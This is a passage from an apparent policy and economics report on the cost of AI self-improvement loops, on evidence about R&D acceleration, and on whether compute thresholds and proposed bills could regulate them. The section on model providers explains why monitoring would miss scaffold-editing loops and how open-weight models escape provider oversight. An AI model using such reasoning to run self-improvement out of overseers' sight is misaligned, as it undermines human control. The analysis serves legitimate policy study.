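| Scheduling, GLM | $0.20 | $0.48 | $1.47 |
| Scheduling, Qwen | $0.12 | $0.64 | $1.72 |

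AgenticEvolve matched OpenEvolve for less money in five of the six settings. It had to score 3 to 26 programs to do so, while a full OpenEvolve run could score up to 180. But with GLM and Qwen, its full runs cost more than OpenEvolve's, because the agent keeps resending a long conversation and those providers charge more for cached text than DeepSeek does. The saving therefore depends on stopping early, which requires a target score. Someone who wants the best program they can get may spend more with AgenticEvolve, though its full runs produced better programs on average.

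Peng and colleagues used only small, cheap models, with five runs per setting, and scored programs with an ordinary computer simulation. If each score required training a model, scoring fewer programs would save much more, but the agent's own experiments might then need training runs too.

*SelfSearch* uses no benchmark tests during its search. The agent reads records of earlier attempts to edit its code, looks for problems it had, and builds tools to fix them. For example, one agent found that a long record had been cut off, so it wrote a text-search tool that a later agent used on real programming tasks. Running two lines of agents for ten generations each cost a total of $6.52 with the GPT models and $4.03 with the DeepSeek models, 13% to 53% less than searches that tested each new agent on ten tasks.

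This moves the testing to the end. At the reported prices, testing the starting agent and both final agents on all three benchmarks cost about $11 with GPT and $21 with DeepSeek, more than the searches. The gains are also uncertain. With DeepSeek, each final agent solved six more of the 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks than the starting agent, and the researchers ran only one full search with each model family.

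*Predict Before You Modify* describes a third approach, which uses tokens to predict an edit's effect. Before each test, a forecasting program estimates how well the edited agent will do on every task. If the predicted score is below the parent's, the agent can revise the edit once. The system tests the result either way and later uses the outcome to improve the forecasts.

The researchers averaged the best score so far over the run, which rewards finding good agents early. Over 40 generations on Polyglot, the forecasting method's average was 46% higher than *Hyperagents*'. With equal token budgets, the lead shrank to 10.9%, so much of the apparent advantage came from using more tokens. On 166 unseen exercises, the median gain over the starting agent was 13.25 points with forecasts and 5.42 without them, a difference of about 13 exercises. With five runs per method, this is fairly good evidence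 that the forecasts help.

### The cost of running the improved agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine's better agents cost more to run than its first one. *SelfSearch* shows that this isn't inevitable:

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek | 5.2 cents per task | 3.3 cents | +5.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek | 3.0 cents | 2.6 cents | +7.8 points |
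| SWE-bench Verified, GPT | 0.96 cents | 0.91 cents | +2.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT | 2.1 cents | 2.2 cents | +11.3 points |

The first row compares the starting agent with the better of the two evolved agents. The other evolved agent cost slightly less than the better one but scored 1.6 points below the starting agent. The better evolved agent cost 38.5% less than the starting agent on tasks that both solved. Tools that return only the relevant part of a file probably reduce the cost, since they shorten the history that is resent to the model.

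The number of tasks needed to recover the cost of the search depends on how much the agent costs to run. In the first row, the agent saves about 1.9 cents per task, so the $4.03 search pays for itself after about 210 tasks. In the third row, it saves only about 0.05 cents per task, so recovering the $6.52 would take roughly 13,000 tasks. When attempts already cost this little, improving the score is a better reason to run a search than saving money.

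### Do the gains compound?

If each improvement makes the next one easier, the cost of a given gain should fall as the loop continues. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls this "recursive gain", meaning that a system helps produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Faster progress alone doesn't show recursive gain, because a field can speed up even as each step takes more work, if enough people or machines work in parallel.

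The evidence from agent experiments is thin. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better with improved editors than with a fixed one, but each version ran only once. In a similar comparison, *SelfSearch* found a lead of 1.7 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek, or about two to four tasks out of 120. Weng and colleagues saw faster improvement in the middle and late stages of their runs, but they also switched from Haiku to Sonnet partway through. All five methods in *StudyBench* levelled off or declined.

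Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take for AI progress as a whole to keep accelerating by itself. Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without extra people or computing power if

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Based on past models, a 1% increase in efficiency appears to add about 0.065 points to the index.

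A 10% rise in research effort therefore raises efficiency by 10% and the index by about 0.6 points. For each round of improvement to be as large as the last, that 0.6-point gain must make research another 10% more productive, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

The researchers' rough estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises productivity by 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released with the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. Studies from around that time found no clear productivity benefit from AI, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold benefit. Spreading that over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point. At that rate, an initial 10% boost leads to a second boost of about 5.5%, then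 one of about 3%, so research gets a lasting lift but progress doesn't keep accelerating by itself as the further boosts die out.

This conclusion depends heavily on the first term. Suppose research effort triples each year, as before, but efficiency grows faster. The product of the three terms then changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Product if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | Product if AI makes them twice as productive |
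|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6 times | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The product exceeds 1 with the highest growth estimate and the fourfold benefit. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Total research effort also rises by less than people's productivity does, because research needs computing power as well as labour. The product is therefore probably below 1, though a higher value is consistent with the data.

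The feedback seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a test of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

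A fast start could stall. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. AI may also speed up easily checked work, such as code optimization, while other parts of the research still wait for people or large experiments. Progress would then speed up only until those slower parts became the bottleneck.

The writer Ramez Naam made a more general sceptical argument in 2014. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so the improvement would not continue. Nobody knows how the difficulty actually grows with intelligence, but the example shows that a system's ability to design other systems is not enough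 to make progress accelerate.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on extensive access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

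In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this.

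Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

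Progress can double in speed without the loop sustaining itself. In the economic model, a product of 0.56 would eventually multiply an outside boost to research by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, without runaway acceleration. Anthropic's compute spending has also been growing about fourfold a year, so the company may be paying more for each step even as the steps come faster.

### Two scenarios for the next year

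Improving an agent on an existing benchmark with a small model, as a university group might, costs less than searching for small gains on harder tasks with a frontier model.

| | Cheaper | Dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | 0.7 cents (DeepSeek's 2.1 cents after a threefold price cut) | $12 (about twice the Sonnet 4.5 price, for harder tasks) |
| Tests during the search | 1,845 (half the original number, thanks to better screening) | 4,800 (80 agents on 60 tasks) |
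| Final tests | 1,000 (first and best agents on 500 tasks) | 12,000 (first agent and five finalists on 2,000 tasks) |
| Edits | 80 at 18 cents | 80 at $12 |
| Cost of one run | About $35 | About $203,000 |
| Cost of five runs | About $175 | About $1 million |

The threefold price cut is a guess, slightly larger than the 2.4-fold cut that sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency would allow. Even if prices stayed the same, five runs in the cheaper scenario would cost only about $525. The more expensive scenario assumes no price cut, because frontier developers have so far tended to offer better models at similar prices. Both scenarios exclude the cost of labour and of the machines that run the tests.

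Both outcomes could easily happen in the same year, for groups with different aims. Most of the gap comes from the price of an attempt, which differs by a factor of about 1,700, while the number of attempts differs by a factor of six. A group in the more expensive scenario could save about $59,000 by searching with a small model and using the frontier model only for the final tests. The remaining $144,000 is spent on checking whether the finalists are really two points better.

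## Who can run such a loop today, and would a compute threshold reach them?

Anyone who can program and has about $100 can run a self-improvement loop, but only a few companies can afford to train a new frontier model. The compute thresholds in European and American law are based on the number of operations used to train a model. They therefore cover companies that train the largest models, but not loops that only edit a scaffold, however much those loops cost.

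### Who has run the experiments

| What it takes | Examples | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of dollars | Autoresearch for one night ($24), SEAL's two rounds ($72), all of the AI-Supervisor experiments ($80) | One programmer; a group at MIT; a single author |
| Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Mendel Gödel Machine ($1,920), Huxley-Gödel Machine and two rivals ($5,000), Self-Improving Coding Agent ($7,000), Darwin Gödel Machine ($22,000) | Universities, two of them with a company as partner |
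| More than 10,000 GPU-hours | Prime Intellect's optimizer search (14,000), ASI-Arch (20,000) | A computing company; a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| $100 million or more | Frontier training runs | A few AI companies |

These were the prices at the time. Rerunning the Darwin Gödel Machine with small models from 2026 would cost about as much as the AI-Supervisor experiments did.

The four groups that spent thousands of dollars were all based at institutions. Robeyns and colleagues worked at the University of Bristol and the company iGent AI, and the Darwin Gödel Machine came from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper was written by Wang and seven colleagues, all at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The Mendel Gödel Machine paper's first author is at the University of Electronic Science and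 Technology of China, and the team used computing centres in Germany.

None of the four groups is based in the United States. But three of them called models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so American rules could have reached them through those companies. The Mendel team ran a Chinese open-weight model and didn't depend on an American provider.

Many academic groups can't spend this much. Vats and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Boston, could not afford a larger test of their paper-revising system, although it would have cost less than the Bristol group's run. Their hardware also limited them to papers whose code ran on an ordinary processor or a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. This is only one group's experience, but cost also limited how often the Mendel and Darwin Gödel Machine teams repeated their runs. Five SWE-bench runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine would have cost $110,000,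 more than most postdoctoral researchers earn in a year.

For the larger training loops, access to machines can matter more than money. A group with one eight-GPU machine would need about 104 days to supply ASI-Arch's 20,000 GPU-hours, even if nobody else used it. Prime Intellect used idle GPUs, which few universities have.

### What a group needs besides money

The base model has to be good enough to edit an agent. Robeyns and colleagues found that much smaller and cheaper models could run their starting agent and solve many of the benchmark tasks. But they concluded that improving the agent, where one edit could take around an hour of work, required a powerful model. GPT-3.5 had failed in a similar way in the Self-Taught Optimizer. In 2025, using a powerful enough model meant paying for a commercial one. The Mendel result, with an open-weight model that fits on a single machine, suggests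 that this is mostly no longer necessary for coding agents.

A loop also needs an automatic test that measures the right thing, and even experts find one hard to build. The Bristol group wrote its own test, in which the agent had to find definitions in a codebase. The agent never scored above 43%, and the researchers blame poor data, because some of the definitions were in libraries that weren't installed. No edit to the agent could have made those tasks solvable, but money was spent attempting them in every round. The agent also built a search tool that may have worked well partly because the tasks were mostly in Python, so the gain might not carry over to other languages.

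Coding suits these loops because a computer can reset the task. The theory behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine assumes repeatable trials, in which an agent's chance of success on a task doesn't depend on when it tries or what happened before. A Python project in a fresh container comes close to this, but a negotiation or a laboratory experiment doesn't, because people remember the last attempt and materials get used up.

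When no exact test exists, a group can use a language model as the judge, but the judge makes mistakes. Vats and colleagues built an AI reviewer that matched a conference's accept-or-reject decisions 76.2% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 67.2% with MiniMax M2.7. Even with the better model, a loop that relies on this reviewer gets the wrong verdict on about one paper in four. The researchers warn that a stronger AI scientist doesn't help if its reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes.

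Getting the software to run takes less skill than it used to, because the Bristol, KAUST and Mendel groups have all published their code. It still takes some skill, since even KAUST's specialists couldn't complete a full run of the Bristol agent.

Providers also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's entire budget had gone to fresh input, the run would have used 7.3 billion tokens in two weeks, or about 360,000 a minute on average. A new customer's limit may be lower than that, which could stretch the run to months. These limits affect large models most, because a group can spread work on cheap models across several providers.

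### Can a model provider stop a loop?

A provider can read its customers' requests and close their accounts, but recognising a self-improvement loop is harder. The Darwin Gödel Machine's requests for edits looked like ordinary programming jobs. A monitor would have had to pick out the jobs in which the agent was changing its own code, which were 2% of the total by the earlier reconstruction of the bill.

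The tests are easier to notice, because thousands of attempts at the same public benchmark problems form an unusual pattern. But every company that develops a coding agent runs such tests, whether people or programs write the edits. A provider that blocked them would lose some of its best customers.

The terms of service don't help much either. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. That could restrict a loop that trains a model on text from Claude, but not one that only edits a scaffold, since it trains no model. Companies can also be slow to detect violations. MiniMax had collected 13 million exchanges with Claude by the time Anthropic publicly accused it. If a SWE-bench attempt takes 100 exchanges, that would be enough for about 34 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

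A group whose account is closed also keeps its scaffold and can connect it to another model. Liu and colleagues moved their evolved Polyglot agent from Qwen to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it scored 96.9%. A ban in the middle of a run would therefore delay the group and perhaps lower the agent's performance.

A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has no provider to watch it. The developer can't recall the weights, and changing the terms later has little effect on copies already downloaded. If the group rents GPUs, the rental company knows who the customer is and how many hours it used, but normally not what the programs do. The Mendel team's SWE-bench run used eight H100s for four days, which is a small order for a cloud company. A publicly funded computing centre usually asks for a project description, so it may know more about the work than a commercial host.

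Running an open-weight model takes more work than using an API, and a small team may also pay for idle hardware, so groups with nothing to hide will often prefer an API. Monitoring by API providers is therefore likely to cover most ordinary research but miss the people with the strongest reason to avoid being monitored.

### What the thresholds count

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider then has to test it, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that they shouldn't apply.

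The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that, as a rule of thumb, a model that generates text, speech, images or video counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

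California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). It requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which gives the state a regular chance to revise the compute threshold.

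New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed that June also covered some models trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% of maximum speed, the thresholds correspond to these sums:

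| Threshold | FLOP | Approximate cost | Multiple of the largest model in the linear attention search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | $174,000 | 140 |
| EU, modified model with systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.8 million | 4,800 |
| EU, presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10^25 | $17.4 million | 14,000 |
| California and New York | 10^26 | $174 million | 140,000 |

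The published training loops are far below all of these thresholds. SEAL's 24 GPU-hours amount to at most 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest limit for modified models. ASI-Arch's 20,000 GPU-hours could have supplied up to 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP across roughly 1,900 models. Even that total is less than a third of 10^23, and the thresholds apply to each model separately. The AI Act also exempts models that developers make and use only for scientific research, so many of these experiments would fall outside it at any size.

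An agent that edits its scaffold adds nothing to its base model's training compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed no weights, so all its computation was inference, which means running an already trained model. By the earlier estimate, someone could repeat the run almost 70,000 times, using as much computation as a frontier training run, without adding any training compute. At the original API prices this would have cost about $1.5 billion, so only a company with its own chips and models could realistically do it.

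The AI Act closes part of this gap. Its recitals count the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which is inference by one model to help train another. Computation an agent uses to design a better training method doesn't clearly count, although the same amount may improve the next model more.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send summaries of those assessments to the state. A threshold decides which companies have this duty, but the duty covers their internal use of agents too. A leading laboratory's self-improvement loop could therefore fall under SB 53 even if the loop did not train a model.

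### Proposals aimed at self-improvement

Several proposals from 2026 target self-improvement directly, and most select companies or capabilities instead of counting training compute.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) covered in August, would mainly collect information. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators could request a developer's own figures on AI-driven research, including estimates of work that no human reviewed. Pre-release evaluations would also test whether a model can do AI research by itself. The government would learn little about a university's $22,000 experiment, but the bill would cover spending that a training threshold misses, such as the tokens a laboratory's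 own coding agents use.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the systems it would ban by what they can do. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can "easily" modify to do so. If a $100 search for a better scaffold could bring a model up to human level, the model might therefore fall under the ban before anyone ran the search. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is working, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes plans for a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A capability test avoids the problems of counting FLOP, but the regulator would have to measure "human cognitive performance" in a way that holds up in court.

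Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the work. Stan reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) that the agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and regulate the advanced chips those laboratories use. The agency would probably leave the universities alone, although the ban itself might apply to anyone.

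Such a ban is hard to word. Governor Newsom's recommendations from November include a state power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes this as a model designing its own successor without human input. If a new scaffold counts as a successor, the definition covers the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents wrote the next version with no human intervention during the run. If only a new model counts, the definition excludes every scaffold loop but may cover a student who lets autoresearch run overnight.

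California's legislators are trying to avoid this by aiming at the largest developers. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package introduced on 7 December, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI proposed by state senator Jerry McNerney. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, and would make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

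A limit on the share of compute can include inference, which a training threshold can't. A laboratory could still run self-improvement loops under such a limit, but it would restrict how large they could get. One percent of Anthropic's computing budget is about $400 million a year by You's estimate, enough for about 18,000 Darwin Gödel Machine runs at the original price.

A compute threshold would also require someone to decide which computation counts as self-improvement. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes monthly reports that divide compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Agents now do much of the coding in ordinary research, so a company could label the same work as either self-improvement or normal engineering. Independent evaluators would check the reports, but Becker said the cost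 of these checks is still being worked out.

Before California could impose limits, officials would need to make certain findings, for example that AI progress was threatening security, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The state's emergency services office could then restrict automated AI research or delay a model's internal use.

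A draft bill from Senate negotiators could also supersede the state's plans. It would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of these proposals was law when California's legislators introduced theirs.

### Are the loops too small to regulate, or too small to matter?

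The figures could mean that nobody can enforce a restriction on self-improvement. The code is public, a capable base model is free to download, and a run can cost less than a restaurant meal for two. A compute threshold low enough to cover these loops would also cover a huge amount of unrelated work. The $22,000 spent on the Darwin Gödel Machine would rent eight H100s for 46 days, an amount of compute that many machine-learning groups use for ordinary research. A $100 rerun equals 40 GPU-hours, or less than two days on one GPU. Regulators would instead have to inspect what each program does, and scaffold search looks much like normal software development.

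This argument is convincing when applied to a complete ban, but a rule can change behaviour without catching everyone. Universities and companies ran all four of the experiments that cost thousands of dollars. They depend on grants, publications and contracts, so most would probably follow a clear rule, at least in countries that adopted one. A ban would mainly stop people who publish their results, while secretive groups could carry on. That would do more harm than good if the public experiments are low-risk and help others understand the method.

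These loops may instead be too small to need restricting. None has produced a new frontier model. They depend on base models that other companies paid to train, and using a cheap discovery to build a better frontier model still takes a large training run, which a compute threshold can cover.

A better scaffold can still make an existing model more dangerous without new training. For example, a safety test using the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent would have underestimated what Claude could do. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running their own scaffold search before judging a model. At 2026 prices for small models, the search would add perhaps $100 to an evaluation, but a search with a frontier model could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

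The size of frontier training runs is a more serious problem for the second reading. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so California's and New York's threshold would miss many leading models if it applied to each model separately. A company remains covered if it has trained at least one larger model. But a company that reached the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, and stayed there as Kaplan thinks possible, would never become a frontier developer under SB 53.

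Better algorithms make a fixed threshold weaker every year. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 in about 1.3 years (log 10 / log 6). At threefold a year, the same drop would take 2.1 years. The EU's lower threshold would therefore cover such models for longer, but it would eventually miss them too.

A threshold based on a developer's total research compute would be harder to evade. By Denain and Wu's estimates, a limit of $100 million a year would cover OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. ASI-Arch, the most expensive published experiment here, would fall below that limit by a factor of more than 1,000. The threshold would count inference as well as training, and regulators would not have to define self-improvement to decide who is covered. They would need access to company accounts and rules against splitting the spending between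 subsidiaries. They would also have to lower the limit if a much cheaper loop produced a frontier model.
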